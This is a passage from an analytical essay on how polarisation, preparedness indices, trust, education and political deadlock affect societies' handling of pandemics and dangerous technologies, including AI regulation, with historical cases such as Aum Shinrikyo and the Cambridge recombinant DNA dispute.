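These studies compared the two sides of a divided country rather than a divided country with a united one, so none of them measured the effect of polarisation itself. Polarisation seems to have led to deaths in the United States because vaccination became a mark of party loyalty, which need not happen in a divided country. Britain had just spent four years quarrelling bitterly over leaving the European Union, but most adults on both sides soon got vaccinated.

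The political divide in American health outcomes may extend beyond COVID-19. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (2026) used a survey that has followed Americans since they were teenagers in the 1990s, and found that the link between politics and mortality became consistently significant only after 2020.

### Why well-prepared countries seemed to do worse

During 2020, several researchers compared countries' scores on the Global Health Security Index with their COVID-19 deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, lists six analyses from March to October of that year. All six found that countries with higher scores had done worse, the opposite of what would be expected. Haider and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that higher scores were weakly correlated with more reported deaths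 per head (0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

A large part of the explanation is that well-prepared countries record deaths more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared official COVID-19 deaths with estimates of the true number up to the end of 2021. High-income countries had recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. If two countries each lost 100 people per 100,000 but recorded deaths at these different rates, the better-prepared country would report 75 deaths per 100,000 and the other would report 9, so the better-prepared country's death rate would look about eight times as high.

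Age also makes high-scoring countries look worse, because their populations tend to be older and about 80% of the people who died of COVID-19 worldwide were 60 or over. When Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems and held national income constant, a 10% higher score went with about 16% fewer deaths in the first 100 days after a country's first case. After 300 days the figure was about 10%, which was on the edge of statistical significance.

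The date of the comparison matters too. Goldschmidt followed 20 European countries, which have fairly similar age structures. In July 2020 the correlation between score and death rate was +0.52. It had disappeared by the end of that year, and by the end of 2021 it was −0.71, meaning that the better-prepared countries had clearly lower death rates. Bulgaria, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in mid-2020 and among the five with the highest a year later. Vietnam, which many writers praised in 2020 for succeeding with a mediocre score, mostly had fewer than ten new cases a day until April 2021, but more than 13,000 a day by September.

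Counting the studies on each side gives a poor picture of the evidence because so many of them are early papers. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of the index and mortality. Seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three found fewer and three found no link. (One study is counted in two groups because its result reversed as the pandemic went on.) Many of the seven used reported deaths without correcting for unrecorded ones.

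Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, had already found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality after adjusting for age. The case for their corrections is strong, but some of the people on both Ledesma papers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, so they had an interest in the result.

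Even so, Bollyky and colleagues also allowed for unrecorded infections and deaths, and for age in the fatality ratio, so these corrections don't fully explain why they found no such link across 177 countries. Unlike Ledesma's 2024 paper, they separated infections from fatality, adjusted for more characteristics and set a stricter threshold. They also used the 2019 edition of the index, whereas Ledesma's paper mainly used the 2021 edition, whose scores came out nearly two years into the pandemic and may partly reflect governments' responses to it.

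Both groups also relied on estimates from the same American institute. Where a country keeps poor records of deaths, the institute estimates deaths with a model based partly on other facts about the country, so a correlation between those facts and the estimated deaths may come partly from the model.

The PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality among countries on continents, but had no meaningful relationship with it among islands. An island can keep a virus out by closing its borders, whatever the quality of its hospitals.

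Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend the index on other grounds. They argue that no single number can represent how well a country did over several years, and that laboratories and emergency plans achieve little if leaders don't use them or the public doesn't trust them. They consider these capacities necessary but not sufficient for a good response. The purpose of an index, in their view, is to find gaps that a government can fill, and governments can't realistically hold one another to account for the quality of their leaders.

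This is a sensible account of the index's purpose, but a list of gaps is useful only if filling them saves lives. Comparing scores with deaths is one of the few ways to find out whether it does. The argument also does not show that everything on the list is necessary.

### Rich countries, poor countries and the "risk environment"

The newest study avoids the problem of modelled deaths. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used only countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, which left them with 59. They projected the trend of 2015–2019 forward to estimate how many people would have died without a pandemic, and then calculated

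*excess mortality ratio = (observed deaths − expected deaths) / expected deaths*

so that a ratio of 0.10 means 10% more deaths than expected. Countries without complete records tend to be poor, so the 59 are mostly richer ones.

Across all 59 countries, those with higher index scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When Jang and colleagues divided the countries into advanced and emerging economies, the link weakened within each group and in most years was no longer statistically significant. Advanced economies averaged 58 points on the index and emerging ones 47, and the advanced economies also had fewer excess deaths in those two years, so a chart of all the countries would show a slope even if the score made no difference within either group. The invented table of 40 societies in the first section worked the same way. Goldschmidt's results for 20 European countries are consistent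 with this explanation, since income per head predicted excess mortality about as well as the index did.

Dividing the sample leaves fewer countries in each group and a narrower range of scores, so a real effect could go undetected. Income may also be partly a mediator, if good government helped make a country rich.

Emerging economies also had about 10% more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, even excluding official COVID-19 deaths. In advanced economies, the figure was close to zero. Jang and colleagues attribute the excess in emerging economies largely to disrupted health care, though some of it must be deaths from undiagnosed COVID-19.

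In a separate analysis of 2021, Jang and colleagues put all six of the index's categories into one model, along with each country's economic group. Only two categories, early detection of outbreaks and "risk environment", were significantly linked to excess mortality, and risk environment made the largest difference to the model's predictions. The model predicted about 12% more deaths than normal in advanced economies and about 28% more in emerging economies. The capacity of hospitals and clinics mattered less than the researchers had expected.

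Stoto and colleagues list government effectiveness, public confidence in government and trust in medical advice as parts of the risk environment category, and Ledesma and colleagues add social inclusion and inequality. The index's own list for the category also includes armed conflict, the risk of social unrest, orderly transfers of power and adult literacy. This makes it the closest thing in the pandemic research to a single score for a stable and educated society, and it predicted deaths better than the categories about medicine. Stoto and colleagues report that it was also the strongest of the six categories in Ledesma's 2023 study.

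This gives some support to the view that stability and education help, but we can't tell from a combined score whether peace, literacy, trust or competent officials made the difference. Jang's model also had only two economic groups, so a high score for risk environment may partly reflect a country's wealth relative to its group. The domain results come from a single year. When Bollyky and colleagues tested the same category, they found no link with infections or the fatality ratio, perhaps because they had already adjusted more finely for income.

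### Is trust a cause or a result?

Trust is the national characteristic that most plausibly affected outcomes. People are more willing to stay at home if they expect their neighbours to do the same, and more willing to accept a new vaccine if they believe the officials who recommend it. Surveys during the 2009 swine flu pandemic found that Europeans who trusted their government more were also more likely to wash their hands, keep their distance and get vaccinated.

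But people may trust their government because it is competent and honest, and such a government would probably handle an epidemic well even if nobody trusted it. In the 177-country study, trust between people was lowest where corruption and inequality were highest, so trust might be mostly a sign of good institutions. Doing well in the pandemic could also have raised trust. The surveys that Bollyky and his colleagues used took place between 2017 and 2021, so some people may have answered after seeing how their country coped.

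Trust between people had the strongest link with infections, and government effectiveness had none. This counts against the idea that trust is only a by-product of good government, because in that case trust in government should predict infections better than trust between people does, and government effectiveness should predict them too. The argument isn't decisive, because people living under a dictatorship may not say in a survey what they think of their rulers, which would weaken the measured link between trust in government and infections.

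Comparing countries at a single point in time can't separate these possibilities. National averages also don't show whether the trusting people in a country were the ones who avoided infection. Following the same places over time would help more, especially where trust changed for reasons unrelated to the disease.

Liberia comes closer to that than most cases. When Ebola arrived in 2014, the country had been at peace for only 11 years after a long civil war, and only about half of its adults could read. Many people at first suspected that the government had invented the disease to attract foreign aid. In surveys, Liberians who trusted the government less were also less likely to follow its instructions. As Bollyky and colleagues recount, the response then turned to people whom communities already trusted, training youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and look for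 the sick. The epidemic ended the next year. Foreign treatment centres and thousands of aid workers had also arrived, so it is hard to say how much of the success was due to trust, but Liberia stopped the disease without first having a trusted state or a well-educated population.

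## Does education improve judgement about technological risk, and does it also equip people to do harm?

Liberians did not need much schooling to follow a pastor's advice about Ebola, but people who put their hopes in education usually expect it to do more than help people follow advice. They argue that educated citizens can understand the evidence about a technology and will therefore worry about the right dangers. These citizens should then vote for leaders who take those dangers seriously and accept rules that burden them, such as reactor safety standards that make electricity more expensive. (Schooling might also make countries more democratic, but that is a question about institutions.) Choosing good leaders and accepting good rules both depend heavily on judging the dangers correctly, because people who misjudge a danger have no particular reason to pick the right leader or rule for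 it.

Researchers who study science communication call one version of this argument the deficit model. According to this model, the public disagrees with scientists because it lacks knowledge, so better teaching should bring agreement.

### Science literacy and climate change

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested the deficit model on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Each person rated the risk from climate change on a scale of 0 to 10. They also answered science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and took a 14-problem test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers.

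People with higher scores were very slightly less worried. If ignorance explained a lack of concern, they should have been more worried. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, so each measure shared under 1% of its variation with concern (the square of the correlation).

People's values mattered far more. "Hierarchical individualists", who are comfortable with social rank and dislike interference with private choices, gave climate change an average rating of 3.15. "Egalitarian communitarians", who lean the other way on both counts, gave it 7.4. As scores on the two tests rose, concern fell among the individualists (a correlation of −0.12) and rose among the communitarians (0.08). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among people who scored highest. The same was true of nuclear power.

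Kahan and colleagues' best provisional explanation for this was that people benefit socially from believing what their friends believe, and that people who are good with evidence may be better at finding reasons to. One person's view of climate change has no effect on the climate, but it can lose that person friends. A refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about warming may find his colleagues avoiding him, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. The researchers wanted experiments to test this explanation.

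In the study, knowledge did little to bring people together or drive them apart, although the study is often cited as proof that knowledge divides people. Within each group, knowledge accounted for only about 1% of the variation in concern, while the groups differed by more than four points out of ten. The survey also measured how far people agreed rather than how well they judged, because a rating from 0 to 10 has no correct answer. A well-informed person could reasonably give nuclear power a low score or a high one.

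### Where education widened the gap and where it didn't

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, studied answers on six issues from the 2006 and 2010 General Social Survey, a large American survey. They measured education by highest qualification, by whether the person had taken science at both school and college, and by a science quiz. The table shows whether the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among people who were more educated by each measure. "Yes" means that chance would produce the result less than 1% of the time.

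| Issue | People in the analysis | Higher qualifications | Science courses | Science literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | yes | yes | yes |
| Big Bang | 2,058 | yes | yes | no |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | yes | yes | yes |
| Climate change | 141 | no | yes | yes |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | no | no | no |
| Genetically modified food | 835 | no | no | no |

The effect for evolution was moderate. Each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale lowered the odds that someone accepted human evolution, and the drop was larger among people with a graduate degree. Their odds ratio per step was about 28% smaller than that of people who had not finished high school. The climate result is based on only 141 people and did not appear for general education, so it only weakly supports the idea that schooling itself polarises people about climate.

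The last two rows are the most relevant to new technologies. Nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of molecules, and genetically modified food were both controversial, but neither had become a party issue. More educated liberals and conservatives were no further apart on them than less educated ones. The samples are too small to rule out a weak effect. But for general education, the estimates suggest a slightly smaller gap among the more educated, and their margins of error make a widening as large as the one for evolution unlikely.

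Drummond and Fischhoff cautiously suggest that better-educated people are more likely to know when their party or church has taken a side, and so what they are supposed to think. They also suggest that education may make people better at defending what they already believe, or may raise their confidence faster than their knowledge. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these three explanations or show that education causes the gap.

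The public can also judge a technology poorly when it isn't a party-political issue. In 2015 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 88% of the scientists it surveyed thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, against 37% of the public. Higher qualifications and science courses made little difference to whether people agreed with the scientific consensus on any of the six issues. People who scored higher on a science quiz were more likely to agree with it on the Big Bang, evolution and nanotechnology. People who trusted scientists more were more likely to agree with it on all six issues, whatever their level of education. This fits the pandemic studies, in which trust between people predicted infections better than most other national characteristics, though trust in science did not.

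### Does skill with numbers make people more biased?

People can disagree more without reasoning worse, so the experiment Kahan wanted had to test how people handle new evidence. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed Americans a small table of results from an imaginary study. Some participants read that the study was about a skin cream, and others that it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

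The tables were hard to read correctly. In an example from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The cities with gun control did better, because crime rose in 75% of them, compared with 84% of the others. But a reader who compared only 223 with 107 could conclude that gun control makes crime worse.

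Kahan and his co-authors found that 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. In the skin cream version, people with better numeracy did better whatever the right answer was. In the gun version, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. Among people who scored three out of nine on the numeracy test, those whose politics suited the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't. Among people who scored seven, the gap was 45 points. That 20-point difference between the gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so it could have been as low as four.

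Researchers call this "motivated numeracy". The idea is discouraging because it implies that a course in statistics makes people better at defending their prejudices. Even in the original experiment, however, numerate people read unwelcome results about as well as others did.

Later experiments mostly failed to find the effect. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) cites six failed replications, three with mixed results and one success, in Australia. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, reports one of the failures. Kahan and Peters had objected that the samples in earlier failures were too small and too unlike the American public. Stagnaro and his co-authors therefore recruited 2,355 people from a representative American panel, about twice as many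 as in the original study, after one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was good enough. They published their plan in advance and used five topics: guns, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, so politics did bias their reading. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the original topic, the pattern leaned the opposite way. Politics shifted accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and by 2 points among the more numerate half, although this difference could be due to chance.

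This is the better evidence because the sample was larger and the researchers committed to their analysis beforehand, but it doesn't settle every case. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports that more numerate people were better at telling two imaginary climate studies apart, but its results were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how much their existing attitudes influenced them. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, an experiment with 1,114 people, Democrats and Republicans read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns equally well. American voters still divided by party over getting vaccinated, so reading the evidence correctly may not change what people do.

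The survey and experimental findings can both be right. Educated partisans may hold more divided opinions because they know their side's position, but still read an unfamiliar table more accurately than other people.

Presenting information more simply can also partly substitute for education. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism, then showed it to them again with some help. Instructions on how to do the calculation reduced political bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. A government can therefore help people understand a risk by calculating the percentages for them, which is much quicker than raising the numeracy of a whole population.

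### AI and what people know about it

By mid-2025, Americans' general feelings about AI had not split along party lines. In a Pew survey that June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. In this, AI resembled genetically modified food more than climate change, though people who agree about the danger may still disagree about what the law should be. If the parties later come to disagree about how dangerous AI is, the American surveys give no reason to expect that educated voters will avoid dividing along the same lines.

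People who know more about AI are not necessarily more worried about it. Pew's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared 5,410 adults with 1,013 experts. Of the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, against 17% of the public. The experts may be right, but people who expect a technology to do harm are also less likely to make a career of it. The two groups agreed much more about regulation, with a little over half of each worrying more that the government would regulate AI too weakly than too strictly.

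In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that members of the general public who scored lower on tests of how AI works were more willing to use it, largely because it seemed more magical to them. Knowing how AI works appears to make it seem less magical, which is probably useful when a chatbot gives confident medical advice. But willingness to use AI is very different from the ability to judge whether it could cause a catastrophe.

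AI literacy may also make people overconfident. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and her colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems using ChatGPT. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison group without it, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who rated their AI literacy higher were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. This fits the idea that confidence grows faster than knowledge, though people who rate themselves highly on one thing may simply do so on everything.

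All of these results are correlations, but a randomised experiment on a related skill is more encouraging. Andrew Guess and his colleagues (2020) showed people a few short tips on spotting false news. Americans became about 26% better at telling real headlines from false ones, and highly educated Indians about 18% better. The tips made no difference in a largely rural part of northern India, where many people had little schooling. Brief training may work only for people who already have a good deal of schooling. Even where the tips helped, the effect had faded noticeably within weeks.

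### Terrorists with degrees

*Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), by the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková, found little evidence that education makes people less likely to join or support political violence. It compared 129 members of the Lebanese militia Hezbollah who had died in action, mostly in the 1980s, with Lebanese people of similar age. Of the dead fighters, 47% had at least a secondary education, against 38% of the comparison group, and a slightly smaller share came from poor families. In a Palestinian opinion poll from December 2001, support for armed attacks on Israelis was no lower among people with more schooling.

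Krueger and Malečková concluded that any link between education and terrorism is indirect and probably weak. Their figures do not show that schooling makes people violent. An armed group may choose its more competent volunteers, which would make its members better educated than the volunteers as a whole. Biographies of dead fighters also come from the group, which has reasons to make them look impressive.

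For *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected the biographies of several hundred members of violent Islamist groups from Muslim countries. Among those whose university subject they could identify, about 45% had studied engineering, several times the share of engineers among graduates in general.

Gambetta and Hertog found little sign that the groups recruited engineers to build bombs. They argue instead that many engineers had worked hard for a prestigious degree and then found no suitable job in a stagnant economy. Saudi Arabia, where engineers had good prospects, was an exception to the pattern. They also think that engineering attracts more people who like order and clear answers, which would explain why engineers also turn up in far-right groups but rarely in far-left ones. This personality explanation is harder to test than the one about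 jobs.

Nearly all engineers are peaceful, and only a tiny fraction belonged to these groups. But if education doesn't reliably make people less willing to kill, its effect on their ability to kill matters more.

### Aum Shinrikyo

In March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The group had developed in a peaceful, well-educated country. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, who believed the end of the world was coming, had attracted young scientists. His chief chemist had a master's degree, and his chief biologist had done graduate work at Kyoto University. The group also had a lot of money, and the police largely left it alone for several years.

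Even with those advantages, Aum's biological weapons failed. The group tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax from 1990 onwards and released material in and around Tokyo several times. Neighbours of one building complained about a foul smell, but no one is known to have fallen ill from these attacks.

For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed some of the people responsible for the group's weapons work. They found that Asahara gave important work to a few people he trusted, whether or not they were the best qualified, and that secrecy kept the group from getting outside help. They also stress that knowing a procedure from books is different from having the practical skill to carry it out, which people usually learn by working beside someone who has it. Biology degrees gave Aum's members book knowledge but apparently not enough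 practical skill.

We cannot safely assume that the next group will fail in the same way. Aum partly succeeded with a chemical weapon, and its biologists were few and badly managed. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that they were sent by Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. If the FBI was right, a single specialist carried out a deadly biological attack, which Aum's team had failed to do. Ivins died before any trial, and an independent scientific review found the laboratory evidence against him less conclusive than the FBI had suggested.

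Education did not help Japan detect Aum in time either. Traces of a nerve agent turned up near the group's compound in 1994, but the police raided it only after the subway attack.

### Can AI replace laboratory training?

If an AI system can coach a beginner, lack of practical skill may be less of a barrier to misuse. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then attempted tasks that together simulated the kind of work needed to make a virus.

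Only about 5% of the people with AI (four people) and about 7% of those without it (five people) finished the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was on a task that 69% completed with AI and 55% without, which falls just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

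A lack of practical skill still seems to have limited what novices could do in the summer of 2025, even with AI help. AI may still have made a difference. Only nine people finished, too few for the trial to detect a modest effect on completion, and the plausible range for a single task includes AI more than doubling the chance of success. AI models have also improved a great deal since then, so the result may no longer hold even if it was accurate at the time.

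The trial also tested beginners, who are not the most worrying group. Someone with half the necessary skills, like Aum's biologists, might gain more from a good adviser than a beginner would. Years of training also normally put a student among teachers and colleagues who may notice if something is wrong, and a person who learns from a machine at home can avoid that scrutiny.

### Who needs to learn what

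General schooling probably helps people respond to a danger, as it may in natural disasters, more than it helps them prevent one. Voters can support a strict regulator, but there is little evidence that schooling makes them agree on which technologies need one, especially after their parties have taken sides. Science teaching and clear public information are probably most useful before parties take sides.

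Preventing and detecting accidents depends much more on specialists, but training more of them can also raise the risk of deliberate harm. If 100,000 people have the skills to make a dangerous pathogen and one in 100,000 of them would want to, the expected number of people both able and willing is one. Training twice as many people raises that number to two unless the new training also halves the share who are willing, and the evidence on terrorists gives no reason to expect that. Some of the extra specialists will develop vaccines or spot outbreaks, which may outweigh the added danger, depending on what they do after they graduate.

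It is therefore safer to train inspectors, safety engineers and public health staff than to train more people in every advanced skill. But this training helps only if someone employs these people to look for dangers and lets them report what they find.

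## Does domestic political conflict stop a country from regulating dangerous technology?

Inspectors need legal authority to enter a plant and a budget, and in a democracy both come from politicians who are competing for power. Conflict among them could weaken regulation in several ways. A divided legislature may fail to pass rules, or one party may pass them and the next repeal them. People may stop believing experts they associate with the other side. Disputes over other subjects may take up the time needed to regulate a dangerous technology. The research is much better on deadlock than on the other problems, and most of it is about the United States.

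### Deadlock

David Mayhew found in 1991 that the US Congress passed about as many important laws when the two parties shared power as when one party held both Congress and the presidency. But a count of laws leaves out the problems Congress failed to deal with. Binder (2014) tried to include them in *Polarized We Govern?*. For each two-year Congress from 1947 to 2012, she listed the issues that unsigned New York Times editorials raised at least four times and checked how many were still unresolved when that Congress ended.

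Deadlock was more common when the parties were further apart and when the House and Senate disagreed. In 2011–12, Congress left 71% of the main issues unresolved, tying 1999–2000 for the worst record since the Second World War. That figure may be too low, because Binder counted some half-measures as successes. However, Binder used one newspaper's editorials to determine what counted as an issue, and opponents of a proposed law may consider its failure a good result.

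Congress did much better after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Eight of the 35 main issues in 2001–02 arose from the attacks, and Congress acted on all eight but left just under half of the others unresolved. It also agreed to rescue the banks within weeks of Lehman Brothers collapsing in 2008. A polarised legislature can evidently respond to a disaster, but it is worse at acting beforehand, which is a serious weakness if the first disaster could be very large.

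Even a united majority party in Congress can rarely get around deadlock by passing laws alone. James Curry and Frances Lee tracked 254 majority-party priorities over about 30 years. Only 10 of them, or 4%, were clear successes won without support from the minority party and its leaders, according to a University of Maryland news release. A safety law therefore nearly always needs votes from both parties, so its chances depend heavily on whether the technology has become a party issue.

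Toxic chemicals had not fully become a partisan issue by 2016. That year the House voted 403 to 12 to strengthen a 40-year-old chemical safety law, partly because manufacturers were tired of facing different rules in different states. But even near-unanimous support isn't always enough. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew a programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme expired within days. Polarisation had little to do with that failure, which happened because the Senate's rules let one person delay a law that almost everyone supported.

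### Reversals, distrust and distraction

Rules that a president makes alone are the easiest to reverse. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered companies building the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. New governments do not always undo their predecessors' policies. When Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in 2024, it kept the AI Safety Institute they had set up, but renamed it the AI Security Institute.

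The threat of repeal could also weaken a rule while it is still in force, because a company that expects the next government to repeal the rule has less reason to spend money on complying with it.

In the United States, distrust of experts has grown mostly among Republicans. In April 2020, 85% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. By late 2024, 66% did, while the figure for Democrats had barely changed. The party gap in vaccination during the pandemic suggests that this distrust can lead to deaths. Its effect on regulation is less clear, because people who distrust a company's experts may want stricter rules.

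Other political fights can take staff and attention away from dangerous technology. In October 2025 a dispute over health insurance subsidies closed much of the federal government for 43 days. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons sent about 1,400 employees home, which it had never done before, though no accident is known to have followed.

Lawmakers can also miss what they are voting on. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a huge tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. Her vote alone would have defeated the bill. Single cases like these show that distraction can happen, but not how often it leads to worse rules.

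### How the United States and Europe changed places

The political scientist David Vogel argues that American health, safety and environmental rules were usually stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990, and that the positions then reversed. His examples include genetically modified crops, growth hormones in beef and industrial chemicals, all of which the European Union came to regulate more strictly than the United States did. He summarizes his book *The Politics of Precaution* in a 2012 Regulatory Review article of the same name.

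Polarisation is one of three causes Vogel gives for the divergence between American and European regulation. Some of the biggest expansions of American environmental regulation came under the Republican presidents Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush, but from the mid-1990s Republicans in Congress strongly opposed new rules. Centre-right politicians in Europe often continued to support them. The other two causes have less to do with parties. Europeans became more alarmed about risks than Americans did, especially after several regulatory failures in Europe. American courts and agencies also began to require stronger scientific evidence for new rules, while European officials could restrict a product whose risks were still uncertain. We can't tell from Vogel's account how much of the change to attribute to polarisation.

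The change was also smaller than Vogel's examples suggest. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested an earlier version of his claim in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They listed 2,878 risks that researchers had studied, picked 100 at random, and judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004.

| Relative strictness, 1970–2004 | Risks out of 100 |
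|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 33 |
| Europe or the US stricter throughout | 20 |
| Moved towards Europe | 21 |
| Moved towards the US | 14 |
| Went back and forth | 12 |

Averaged over the whole period, neither Europe nor the United States was stricter. Europe did become stricter relative to the United States over that time, by roughly the equivalent of three to six of the 100 risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones, but this shift could be due to chance. Hammitt and colleagues weighted every risk equally, so a change in climate rules would have counted no more than a change in the rules on a minor sport. They note that votes on environmental bills in Congress began to split along party lines after 1990, which fits Vogel's explanation but doesn't prove it.

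Deadlock mostly kept existing American rules in place, because Republican attempts to loosen them mostly failed, as did Democratic attempts to tighten them. That may be tolerable for an old technology that already has good rules, but a new technology usually starts with very few. Vogel describes how California and other states still adopted rules modelled on European ones, and how many global companies applied European standards to everything they sold.

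### Gene splicing in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a group of leading researchers called for a pause on such experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and replaced the pause with safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these rules into official guidelines in June 1976.

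On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting on whether to ban the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Mayor Alfred Vellucci led the opposition, and scientists at the meeting argued on both sides.

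The council paused the riskier experiments and asked a board of residents to study the question. Cambridge Day reports that its members included a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and that none had experience of biological research. The board heard 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than those of the NIH, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The council then voted unanimously, with even Vellucci in favor, to put almost all of the board's recommendations into law.

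Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported in 1977 that scientists had feared a patchwork of harsh local rules and expected Congress to replace it with a national law. Congress never passed one, and the NIH guidelines remained the main national control. Most researchers followed them because they needed federal grants.

Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH, estimated that the recombinant DNA controversy took up at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978. In a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters judges that the NIH's system of oversight "worked reasonably well", and he thinks the controversy delayed the science by two or three years at most. The NIH's advisory committee met in public, brought in more outsiders in 1978 after pressure from the health secretary, and relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience. The NIH also enforced its rules, investigating and later penalising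 Martin Cline, a researcher who tried a genetic treatment on two patients without permission in 1980.

Walters served three terms on that committee, so he is not neutral. Botelho (2019) notes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* that many others have been more critical of how the rules began. They have seen Asilomar as insular, with scientists mostly deciding among themselves. If they are right, the row in Cambridge helped by giving the public a say.

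The rules never had to contain a serious danger, because recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than people had feared. The dispute shows that a country can make workable rules amid loud public disagreement, but it doesn't show that polarisation is harmless, because it wasn't a contest between two political parties. The government also had leverage over the scientists because they depended on its research grants, which AI companies don't.

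### AI rules in a divided America

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from the tax and spending bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Not all 99 senators had opposed the ban. Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. The senators also agreed only to leave the states free to act, which is much easier than agreeing on a national rule.

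Several states did regulate AI. A California law from September 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, due to take effect in January 2027. Since January 2026, a narrower Illinois law has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. Democrats controlled all three state governments, so these laws don't show that rival parties can agree.

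Utah is a better test, because Republicans run it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, wants AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. He says state lawmakers are working across party lines because Congress has not acted (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he withdrew his bill in 2026, and it has not passed.

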